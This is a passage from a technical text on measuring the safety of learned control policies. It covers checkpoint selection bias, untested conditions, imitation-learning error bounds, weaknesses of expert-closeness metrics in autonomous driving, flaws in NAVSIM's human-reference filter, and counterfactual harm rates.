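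Different seeds can produce different kinds of failure. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained the SmolVLA policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations with a real robot arm. The four versions failed to start moving the arm in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. Once the arm started moving, their success rates were similar. A tester who had trained only the fourth version would not have found the fault.

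### Choosing the best checkpoint

Engineers often test many checkpoints and keep the one with the best result. That result is usually too good, because a high score can come from a good policy or a lucky test, and choosing the highest score favours both. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the inequality behind this effect, which people also call the optimizer's curse:

E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ]

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90%, and an engineer tests each for 100 episodes. The highest measured success rate will be about 95% on average, and there is a 69% chance that at least one checkpoint will score 95% or higher.

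Bayesian approval doesn't remove the problem if the engineer submits many checkpoints. If all 12 of Jiang and Yang's checkpoints had a true reliability of 94%, each would have a 4% chance of approval, but the chance that at least one passed would be 39%.

The choice of checkpoints can also change which training method looks better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to do household tasks. On a plate-moving task, the ACT method beat Diffusion Policy when they compared each method's best checkpoint, but the order reversed when they averaged the last five checkpoints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) had found a similar reversal on Atari games, where one paper had reported the highest score during training and another the score at the end.

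Keeping the last checkpoint avoids this bias but may mean using a worse policy. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing a PPO policy on seven tasks, with 30 seeds each: keeping the last policy, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one that did best in separate validation tests of five episodes each. Validation chose a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons. Validation mattered most when performance had fallen late in training. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the last policy was usually almost as good as the best.

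Echevarrieta and colleagues then scored the chosen policies from 500 starting states that they hadn't used for validation. To test safety the same way, an engineer can choose a checkpoint by any method but should then freeze it and estimate its failure probability from new episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose policies by return, so an engineer who cares about safety should also measure safety during validation.

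### Conditions outside the test

More episodes reduce the uncertainty about how a policy performs under the tested conditions, but not under conditions that the test leaves out. Jiang and Yang point out that q could be very different with other winds or sensor noise.

Suppose 1% of real landings involve a strong gust, and a tester runs a million episodes with no strong gusts and no failures. The policy might still crash in every strong gust. Its real failure probability could therefore be 1%, more than 3,000 times the bound from the test, and a billion more calm episodes would not rule this out.

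If the test includes every condition but in the wrong proportions, the possible error has a limit. Let k be the largest number of times by which any condition is more common in use than in the test. Then

p(use) ≤ k × p(test)

If gusts made up 1% of the test but occur in 20% of real landings, k is 20. After 1,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is therefore 6% instead of 0.3%. Importance sampling can give a better estimate, but only if the tester knows both sets of proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that existing test cases often don't follow the conditions of real use, so a tester may not be able to count them towards the required number.

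The tester should therefore decide how to allocate the next episodes before deciding how many to run. *Physical AI* notes that if results vary mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be more useful than adding training seeds. It also notes that changing how often the controller acts, or how many past observations it receives, changes the system under test. Episodes from before such a change are not direct evidence about the new system, even if the network's weights are the same.

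## Scoring a policy by its closeness to an expert

Supporting a safety claim can take thousands of test episodes, so researchers often compare a policy with an expert policy instead. The expert may be a human, a hand-written controller or another trained policy. Researchers may compare the two returns, count how often the policies choose the same action, or measure the distance between their paths. Comparing actions or paths needs only recordings of the expert, so it takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But a policy can do well in any of these comparisons and still be unsafe.

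### The expert's return as 100

Many papers report return on a scale where a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from a widely used benchmark called D4RL:

score = 100 × (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random))

Scoring policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100 lets researchers average results over tasks with very different rewards. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) does this for three tasks. In one, the random policy's average return is −0.57 and the expert's is 36.12, so losing one point of return lowers the score by 2.7. In another, the average returns are −13.26 and −1.75, so losing one point lowers the score by 8.7.

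The formula only shifts and rescales the average return, so it ranks policies in the same order and leaves out the same information. Policy A from an earlier section has a higher average return than policy B but crashes thirty times as often. If B is the expert and a random policy averages −200, A scores 103, compared with 100 for the expert.

Rare disasters barely lower the score either. In D4RL's HalfCheetah task, a simulated running robot, the random policy's return is −280.18 and the expert's is 12,135. A policy that matched the expert in 99% of episodes and had a return of zero in the rest would score 99.0.

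### Matching the expert's actions

If a policy chooses from a list of actions, a tester can measure ε, the share of the states the expert visited in which the policy would act differently. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, researchers often average the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's.

Both measures give every step the same weight. A lander that copies the expert in 999 of 1,000 steps has an ε of 0.1%, but it will crash if its one mistake is in a boundary state.

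*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that, for 27 simulated robot policies, action error tracked success rate more closely when it was measured only during the critical parts of the task. The paper used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Lower error should mean more success, so −1 would be ideal. The correlation was −0.61 for error over every moment and −0.87 for error over the critical parts alone.

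### Distance from the expert's path

Self-driving models often plan the car's positions over the next few seconds. If yₜ is the planned position at step t and ŷₜ is where the human driver went, the average and final displacement errors are:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖

FDE = ‖y_T − ŷ_T‖

Some models propose several plans, and researchers report the error of the plan closest to the expert's, called the minimum average displacement error (minADE). The car can follow only one plan, so a low minADE doesn't show that it would follow a good one.

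Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* that average displacement error (ADE) measures the error at each position separately, and final displacement error (FDE) measures it only at the endpoint. Neither shows whether a car could follow the plan. Suppose a human drives at a steady speed, and a plan places the car 0.3 m ahead of the human, then 0.3 m behind, alternating every half-second. Its ADE is only 0.3 m, but the car would have to switch between accelerating and braking at 4.8 m/s² every half-second. A smooth plan that stays half a metre to one side of the human's path has a worse ADE, 0.5 m, but is easy to follow.

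Like the general trajectory distances in an earlier section, the size of the gap between a policy and the expert doesn't show whether the gap is dangerous. A half-metre gap may be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a cyclist.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores the action or plan that the policy proposes in each recorded situation, but the proposal has no effect on the next situation. A closed-loop test carries out the proposal, so the policy must then act in the situation that results.

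Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s points one degree too far to the left. In an open-loop test, the next recorded situation puts it back on the human driver's path, whereas in a closed-loop test it drifts about 26 cm further left every second until the policy corrects it.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several other reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a plan that differs from the human's but is equally good, and other road users in open-loop tests usually don't react to what the car does. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns plans into steering and braking, and on chance events in the simulator.

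In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. They also found that choosing better recordings and a better error measure made open-loop results much more informative.

### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a classic limit on how much worse than the expert an imitator can be. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of a T-step episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states, then

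C(π) ≤ C(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from a short argument:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so its chance of a mistake averages at most ε per step.
2. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the policy may reach states that the expert never visited. It could then do badly at every remaining step, which adds at most T to the cost.
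4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

Step 2 also limits the failure probability, because a policy that never departs from the expert fails only when the expert does:

p(π) ≤ p(expert) + Tε

For a 1,000-step landing, 99.9% agreement gives Tε = 1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee at most one extra failure per 100 landings, the policy would have to agree with the expert in 99.999% of states. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, confirming this would take about 300,000 independent states without a disagreement.

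These are worst-case limits, but errors can compound this way. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it relies on its own predictions.

The limit is lower if the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. If a tester measures ε in the states that the policy itself reaches, and recovering from a single mistake adds at most u to the expert's total cost, then the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the limit is 5 instead of 1,000. In a boundary state, however, the expert can't recover from a wrong action, so u may be as large as the number of steps left.

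Ross and colleagues used this idea in a training method called DAgger. The expert gives the correct action for each state the policy reaches, and the policy trains on these labels as well as the original demonstrations.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable for imitators trained with log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If one network handles every step and can represent an expert that never acts at random, their limit grows only in proportion to T, or not at all if the range of the total reward is fixed.

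Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when controls are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth in their example. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it in general.

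### Distance and closed-loop driving scores

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see whether open-loop scores predict how well models drive. They measured closed-loop performance with the driving score from Bench2Drive, which tests models on 220 short simulated routes. The score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

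The reported rank correlation between displacement error and driving score across seven models is −0.36 (p = 0.43), but the figures in the paper's table give about −0.14. Neither correlation can be distinguished from chance. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73, but a driving score of only 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the highest driving score, 65.89.

Seven models are too few to rule out a useful relationship, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.79 to be statistically significant.

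### NAVSIM's rule-based score

NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, scores a plan by what would happen if the car followed it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, describe the process. The model plans the next four seconds from a recorded moment, and a simulated car follows the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C)/12

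NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, EP measures its progress, and C measures ride comfort. A plan that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 scores about 0.92. If NC or DAC is 0, the score is 0. An extended version adds more rules and a filter that ignores violations the human driver also committed, which the next section examines.

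This is still an open-loop test, because the model never has to replan from the state its own plan led to. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight models (p = 0.002).

| Model | NAVSIM score | NC | EP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
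| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The correlation with driving score was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for the collision part, which is not statistically significant with eight models. One reason for the weak correlation is that the collision scores are all between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences decide the ranking. These differences could still matter for safety, since SafeDrive falls 0.5 points short of a perfect collision score and VADv2 falls 1.7 short.

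The driving score also combines safety with route completion. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes its route scores higher (60) than one that stops safely halfway (50). The low correlation therefore doesn't show that NAVSIM's collision score predicts closed-loop collisions poorly. Testing that would require each model's closed-loop collision rate.

The reward for progress may explain SafeDrive's results. It has the best collision score of the eight models and ranks third on NAVSIM, but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. They also say the driving scores in this comparison leave out slow-driving penalties, though a cautious car could still lose points by not finishing its routes. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both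 rank above it in closed-loop driving, so if caution is the cause, it must show up mainly over longer drives. Chance may also play a part, because the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

### Close to the human path before a collision

Zhang and colleagues tested a model called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. They measured how far its plans were from the human driver's path. The median distance was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes that the car completed.

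The human path may have been unsafe in some of the simulated traffic, so we can't conclude that staying close to it causes collisions in general. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) reports that 81% of HUGSIM's scenarios add vehicles that weren't there when the human drove. A replay of the human's drive scores 0.88 out of 1 without these vehicles but 0.15 with them. An early collision also leaves the car less time to drift from the human path.

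Zhang and colleagues then kept each plan's endpoint and smoothed the positions before it, so that the car could follow the plan more easily. On 34 scenes, this changed the ADE of VaVAM's and UniAD's plans by only 3 cm on average, and UniAD's plans moved slightly further from the human path. Yet the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD.

This is stronger evidence that displacement error can miss something important about driving. It is weaker evidence about safety, because HUGSIM's score also includes progress and comfort. On the full set of 185 scenes, the overall score rose for all five models tested, but the no-collision score fell for three of them:

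| Model | Overall score, before → after | No-collision score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 52 → 54 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 69 → 72 |
| LTF | 17.9 → 20.7 | 44 → 38 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 55 → 52 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 63 → 62 |

### Models that plan turns but can't drive them

Gao and colleagues tested four leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, the models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns. When the same models drove turns in three closed-loop simulators, they passed only 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule.

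Part of the difference came from the states in which the models had to plan. Inside junctions, a model called garage planned paths that strayed more than 1 m from the human path in 2–3% of moments when it started from the human's recorded positions, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by its own driving.

Small errors in direction could cause a failure. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. The car then failed between about a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the model, but only if the rotation was towards a particular side. In turns that had failed, the researchers rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating the plans by the same amounts in random directions rescued only 3.

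### A reference motion the robot could not perform

An expert's behaviour is a poor standard for a policy if the machine it controls can't reproduce that behaviour. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to copy a hand-written motion of standing on one leg. To balance like this, the robot needs its centre of mass above the supporting foot. In the reference pose, the centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of that foot, so a robot that copied the pose exactly would fall over.

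Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the way the policy explored, but none produced a policy that stood on one leg. The policy had to depart from the reference to stay upright, so a greater distance from the "expert" could mean a safer robot.

An average also hid how far the policy was from the reference. During one leg lift, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians), which the peak error would have shown. But the average error over all joints and times was only 0.06–0.07 radians, well below the limit of 0.25 that Bora had set for moving on to a harder version. If one joint out of ten misses by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion, it adds only 0.03 radians to the average.

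Bora corrected the reference by leaning the supporting leg 20 degrees, which brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of where it needed to be. The other foot then stayed off the ground throughout a replay of the corrected motion without a learned policy. A tester can run the same check on any reference motion before using it to score a policy.

### When closeness to an expert is informative

Closeness to an expert can be a good guide when comparing versions of one model. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the self-driving company Waymo, describes driving models that share a basic design but were trained with different amounts of computation. As computation increased, both displacement error and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell steadily. The report suggests that earlier studies found no link between the two because they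 compared models that differed in many ways at once.

The link may partly result from how the report defines failure. A simulation counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human did. A model that imitates the human's speed more closely would therefore have fewer failures even if it caused just as many collisions.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports displacement error and closed-loop safety separately for one model design trained on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million examples. Displacement error fell by about 12% each time the data doubled. The safety score rose quickly at first, but its growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. The paper suggests that once a model follows the human path fairly well, the remaining small errors matter little for safety in most situations.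 Further gains may depend more on adding examples of difficult situations.

Even within one family of policies, how well action error predicts success can depend on what changes between versions. In *Critical Interval MSE*, action error ranked robot policies almost perfectly when only the length of training varied. When the amount of training data varied, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. Error can also be unreliable when only the length of training varies. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations could perform 50–100% worse than the best checkpoint.

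Closeness is also more informative if the policy stays near states that the expert visited. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation can work well when the expert's actions keep the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The policy then has examples of how to correct small errors.

If the expert is a controller that can act from any state, a tester can measure agreement in the states that the policy reaches. This would reveal mistakes that recordings of the expert miss, and the smaller limit of uTε would apply if the expert can recover from them. But that limit covers only the cost that the policy adds to the expert's, so even perfect agreement can't make the policy safer than the expert.

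## When the expert makes mistakes

If an expert breaks a safety rule, a policy that copies the expert closely will usually break it too. A tester who treats the expert as the standard may then count the violation as correct. NAVSIM's extended score explicitly excuses a policy's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene.

### NAVSIM's human-reference filter

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the rule as a filter on NAVSIM's separate checks, such as whether a plan keeps to its lane or obeys traffic lights. Let m be the score on one check, where 1 is a pass and 0 a complete failure. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes the filter as:

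filter(m) = 1 if m(human) = 0, otherwise m(policy)

A plan that runs a red light but is otherwise perfect gets 0, because its traffic-light score of 0 multiplies the rest of the score. If the recorded driver also ran the light, the filter changes the traffic-light score to 1 and the plan gets full marks.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. A driver may have a good reason to break a rule, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. The recorded map or labels may also be wrong, so that the driver broke no rule. The second reason is plausible, because the scorer marks the human driver at fault for a collision in ten of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so together they cover at most about 115 hours, and ten real crashes in that time would be very unlikely.

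Cao and colleagues also warn that the filter could hide important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The filter applies to eight of the nine checks in recorded scenes, according to *WA-JEPA* (2026), but not to the synthetic scenes that NAVSIM uses to test how a policy recovers from its own errors.

Another weakness of the formula is that it accounts for whether the human failed the check, but not for how badly the policy failed it. If the human drifted slightly out of lane to get around a parked van, a plan that swerves across the road still gets a pass for lane keeping.

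### What the filter did to training data

Some developers also use NAVSIM's scorer to produce training labels for planners such as GTRS-Dense, which rates 16,384 candidate paths in each scene and picks one. If the human driver failed a check, the filter marks every candidate as passing it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured the filter's effect by generating the labels again without it and comparing the two sets in all 103,288 training scenes. The filter changed labels in 12,576 scenes (12.2%). In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), it erased a distinction between candidates that had passed a check and candidates that had failed it, which the planner would otherwise have trained on.

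| Check | Scenes in which the human failed | Median number of failing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 16,384 |
| Drivable area | 0 | not applicable |

A path fails lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of the route for about two seconds outside a junction. In a typical excused case, 88% of the candidates had failed, and the filter changed all of those failures to passes. For traffic lights, the loss was often smaller than it appears in the table, because in about half of the excused scenes every candidate had failed, so the check couldn't have helped the planner choose between them.

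Most of the excused paths were very different from the human's. In scenes where the filter removed a lane-keeping distinction, the human's largest deviation from the centre of the route had a median of 1.43 m, compared with 6.09 m for the excused paths. Only 9.1% of these paths stayed within half a metre of the human's throughout.

These figures exaggerate the damage in one respect. About two-thirds of the excused candidates also left the drivable area, and the filter never changed the labels for that check, so the planner still learned that something was wrong with those candidates. Across all the checks used in training, the filter changed 1.4% of the labels.

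Guo and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well the trained planner's ratings separated candidate paths that passed lane keeping from those that failed. The median AUROC was 0.71 in new scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, compared with 0.98 in other scenes with a similar number of failing candidates.

Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the network's ratings got worse in scenes where a human leaves the lane. Guo and colleagues also looked at its ratings for staying on the drivable area, whose labels the filter had not changed, and those worsened much less. Hydra-MDP, a second planner trained on the same labels, showed a similar gap, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.98.

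### Retraining without the filter

The best evidence that the labels themselves mattered comes from further training. Guo and colleagues trained GTRS-Dense for another 300 steps with three random seeds, using either the published labels or the labels from before the filter was applied. They then scored the resulting planners with the filter switched off.

| Measure | Effect of using unfiltered labels |
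|---|---|
| AUC for lane keeping, excused scenes | 0.11 to 0.13 higher |
| Lane-keeping score, scenes where the human failed a check | 2.5 to 3.5 points higher |
| Lane-keeping score, other scenes | 0.3 to 0.7 points higher |
| Consistency between successive plans | lower, especially where the human failed a check |
| Overall score | no reliable difference |

The loss of consistency matters because a planner that keeps changing its plan can make a car swerve or brake unnecessarily. Consistency fell by 4.2 to 5.7 points more in the scenes where the human had failed a check than in the others. It has the same weight in the overall score as lane keeping, so the loss in consistency may have partly cancelled out the gain in lane keeping. That weight is also so small that even a gain of 3.5 points in lane keeping adds less than half a point to the overall score.

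This short experiment shows that the choice of how to excuse the human's mistakes can change how a policy drives without changing its headline score. The network had already trained with the filter, so the experiment doesn't show what a planner would learn if it trained on unfiltered labels from the start. Better lane keeping also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

### A blind planner that beat the human

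In an earlier audit of NAVSIM's scoring, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a planner called Ignore-All that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 on 12,146 test scenes, while a replay of the human's driving scored 74.0.

The cause was a numerical fault. Before simulating a plan, the scorer solves a set of equations to work out the car's speed from the planned positions. With one combination of software versions, the solver could return absurd answers. In one case it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s, and the simulated car ended up kilometres from the road.

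The same fault affected the replay of the human's drive, so the replay failed the road and lane checks in almost every scene. The filter then ignored every planner's failures on those checks. It seldom ignored collisions, because the replayed car was kilometres away and rarely hit anyone.

Wei and colleagues separated the fault from the filter by changing one at a time:

| Scoring method | Human replay | PDM-Closed | Ignore-All |
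|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solver, filter on | 74.0 | 67.1 | 79.6 |
| Faulty solver, filter off | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Speeds taken directly from positions, filter on | 88.9 | 86.2 | 13.3 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that knows where the other vehicles are. Without the filter, the scores were near zero, and anyone would have noticed the fault. The filter didn't cause the fault, but it hid it and gave credit for it, so the scores looked plausible.

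Wei and colleagues don't know how many published results the fault affected, because researchers rarely report the relevant software versions. The fault doesn't explain the findings about training labels. Guo and colleagues checked the human replays in all the training scenes and found none that had strayed from the planned path in this way.

### Narrower ways to excuse a violation

Switching the filter off would bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Wei and colleagues note that in busy scenes, strict scoring can give both the human and PDM-Closed a zero, which is hard to accept if the human drove sensibly.

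One alternative is to leave out a check wherever the human failed it, instead of marking every path as a pass. Guo and colleagues also tried this in training. Lane keeping improved over the whole test set, but the effect wasn't clear in the scenes where the human had failed the check.

A tester could also excuse a violation only up to the size of the human's own. If the human strayed 1.4 m from the centre of the route, a plan that strayed 1.2 m would pass and one that strayed 6 m would fail. In the training data, 84.7% of the excused lane-keeping candidates strayed further than the human, so this rule would have excused only about 15% of them. It would still excuse violations where the human had no good reason to leave the lane. Someone has to examine at least a sample of the human's violations to find out how many were justified.

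Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often the human failed each check and how often the filter turned a policy's failure into a pass. They also recommend including a blind planner in every comparison. If the blind planner wins, the score can't be measuring how well a policy responds to traffic. A tester making a safety claim should also report the violation rate without the filter.

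### How an expert's faults reach the policy

The filter makes the expert's mistakes the standard in a way that is unusually easy to see. The same can happen when a tester rewards a policy for behaving like the expert.

The argument that limited an imitator's extra failures in the previous section also limits how many of the expert's failures it can avoid. If the two disagree in a share ε of the expert's states and an episode lasts T steps, then

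p(π) ≥ p(expert) − Tε

If the expert breaks the safety rule in 2% of episodes and Tε is 0.5%, the policy must break it in at least 1.5%, and this minimum rises toward 2% as the policy matches the expert more closely.

An expert trained to maximize return isn't trained to avoid unsafe behavior that its reward doesn't penalize. In an earlier section, Lunar Lander policies that averaged more than 200 points broke a speed limit in 15.7% of episodes. A tester who used one of these policies as the expert would give full marks to a policy that copied it exactly, including its speeding.

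An expert can also have a habit that is harmless when the expert does it but dangerous when a learned policy imitates it. Guo and colleagues describe work by Zimmerlin and colleagues (2024), who changed how a simulated expert driver braked for pedestrians. The expert hit pedestrians as often as before, but policies trained on its new demonstrations hit them about a quarter as often as policies trained on the old ones. Testing the expert alone would not have revealed the problem with its old braking.

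### People who misjudge the machine

A human expert may know exactly what the machine should do but have wrong beliefs about how it moves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. In their version of the task, the landing pad was not always in the middle. The policy often crashed before it moved far enough sideways. The researchers attribute this to people failing to allow for gravity.

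The demonstrators were ten people playing a game, not trained pilots, so the study doesn't show how often real experts make this mistake. But agreement with a human can still be a bad sign, as in these flights, where a policy that braked in time would have disagreed with the demonstrators when it mattered most.

One response is to infer the people's goal and train a policy to reach it, instead of copying their actions. Here the unknown goal was the position of the pad. But to infer the goal, a program has to assume something about how people act. If it assumes they fly almost perfectly, it may take a crash short of the pad as evidence that the pad was nearer.

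Hong and colleagues studied how much such a wrong assumption matters. Let θ be the true goal, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the way people really act and π̃ the way the program assumes they act. Under a condition on how smoothly behaviour changes with the goal, they prove that

E[‖θ̃ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in an earlier section, averaged over the states people visit, and c is a constant that depends on the task. A more accurate model of people therefore lowers the upper limit on the error. In the paper's experiments, the error in the inferred pad position also shrank as the assumed behaviour came closer to that of the ten players.

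Without the smoothness condition, this guarantee does not hold. Hong and colleagues construct cases in which a tiny error in the model of human behaviour causes a very large error in the inferred goal. They consider these cases unlikely in practice because the model has to be wrong at exactly the recorded actions.

### Short records and better alternatives

An expert with no recorded accidents may just have been lucky. Suppose the drivers in NAVSIM's training scenes, which cover at most 115 hours, had no real crashes. By the 3/n rule, that record would still be compatible with one crash every 38 hours, which would be a terrible rate for a human driver. The recordings can show how people usually steer and brake, but they provide almost no information about how often people crash. To compare a policy with human drivers on rare accidents, a tester needs accident statistics from far more driving,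 under conditions that match the policy's.

A policy scored on how closely it matches an expert also cannot score better than the expert, even if it acts more safely. If a human brakes late and stops 1 m from a cyclist, a policy that brakes early and stops 4 m away has a displacement error of 3 m.

To avoid this ceiling in training, *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains its planner on the human's path and several alternatives in each scene. It generates paths with different speeds and sideways positions, scores them with NAVSIM's rules and keeps a varied set of the best. The resulting planner scored 94.5 on NAVSIM's original scale, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. A policy could still score higher than a person under these rules, which is impossible with displacement error because the human's path is perfect by definition.

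### No worse than the reference

There is a good case for keeping the expert in some role. An expert's behaviour shows what is possible in a given situation, and it can reveal that a written rule is too strict. People also accept the risks of human drivers and existing controllers to some degree, so a policy more dangerous than the system it replaces needs a very good justification.

This suggests using the expert as a minimum:

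p(π) ≤ p(reference)

This comparison allows the policy to act differently from the reference and to be much safer, unlike a measure of closeness. For the comparison to be sound, the tester must measure both failure probabilities with the same safety rule and under the same operating conditions. The test must also be large enough to show that the policy is no worse, since finding no significant difference in a small test proves very little. Finally, the reference must itself be safe enough for the job.

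The last requirement is easy to forget. The simulated rocket in an earlier section failed in 3.3% of windy landings. A new policy that halved this rate would be a clear improvement, but would still fail about 4,000 times as often as European limits allow for automatic aircraft landings.

### Harm relative to a reference policy

A policy can be safer than the reference on average and still cause failures that the reference would have avoided. In the earlier paired comparison, the old landing policy failed from 30 of 1,000 starts and the new one failed from 12, but the old policy had landed safely from two of those 12.

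Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition of this kind of harm. Let Y(a) be the outcome if the policy takes action a, with higher values better, and let a′ be the reference action. In state x, the harm rate is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

To compare whole policies, they use whatever action the reference policy π⁰ would have taken in the same state:

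HR(x; π, π⁰) = HR(x; π(x), π⁰(x))

If a safe landing counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the new landing policy does harm relative to the old one in 2 of 1,000 cases, or 0.2%.

In one example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

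To train a policy that takes harm into account, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty, β times the harm rate, from the outcome at each step. They tested this on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measuring harm against one fixed treatment. These are the results with β = 5, under the assumption that a patient's outcomes with different treatments are uncorrelated:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Harm rate |
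|---|---|---|
| Trained for outcome only | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Trained with harm penalty | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 38.3% |

The penalty cut harm by about 70% and the outcome by about 16%. Historical treatment, which a tester might have taken as the expert, did worst on both measures. This is weaker evidence against historical treatment than it seems, because Li and colleagues represented it only by how often each treatment occurred overall, which leaves out any skill in matching treatments to patients.

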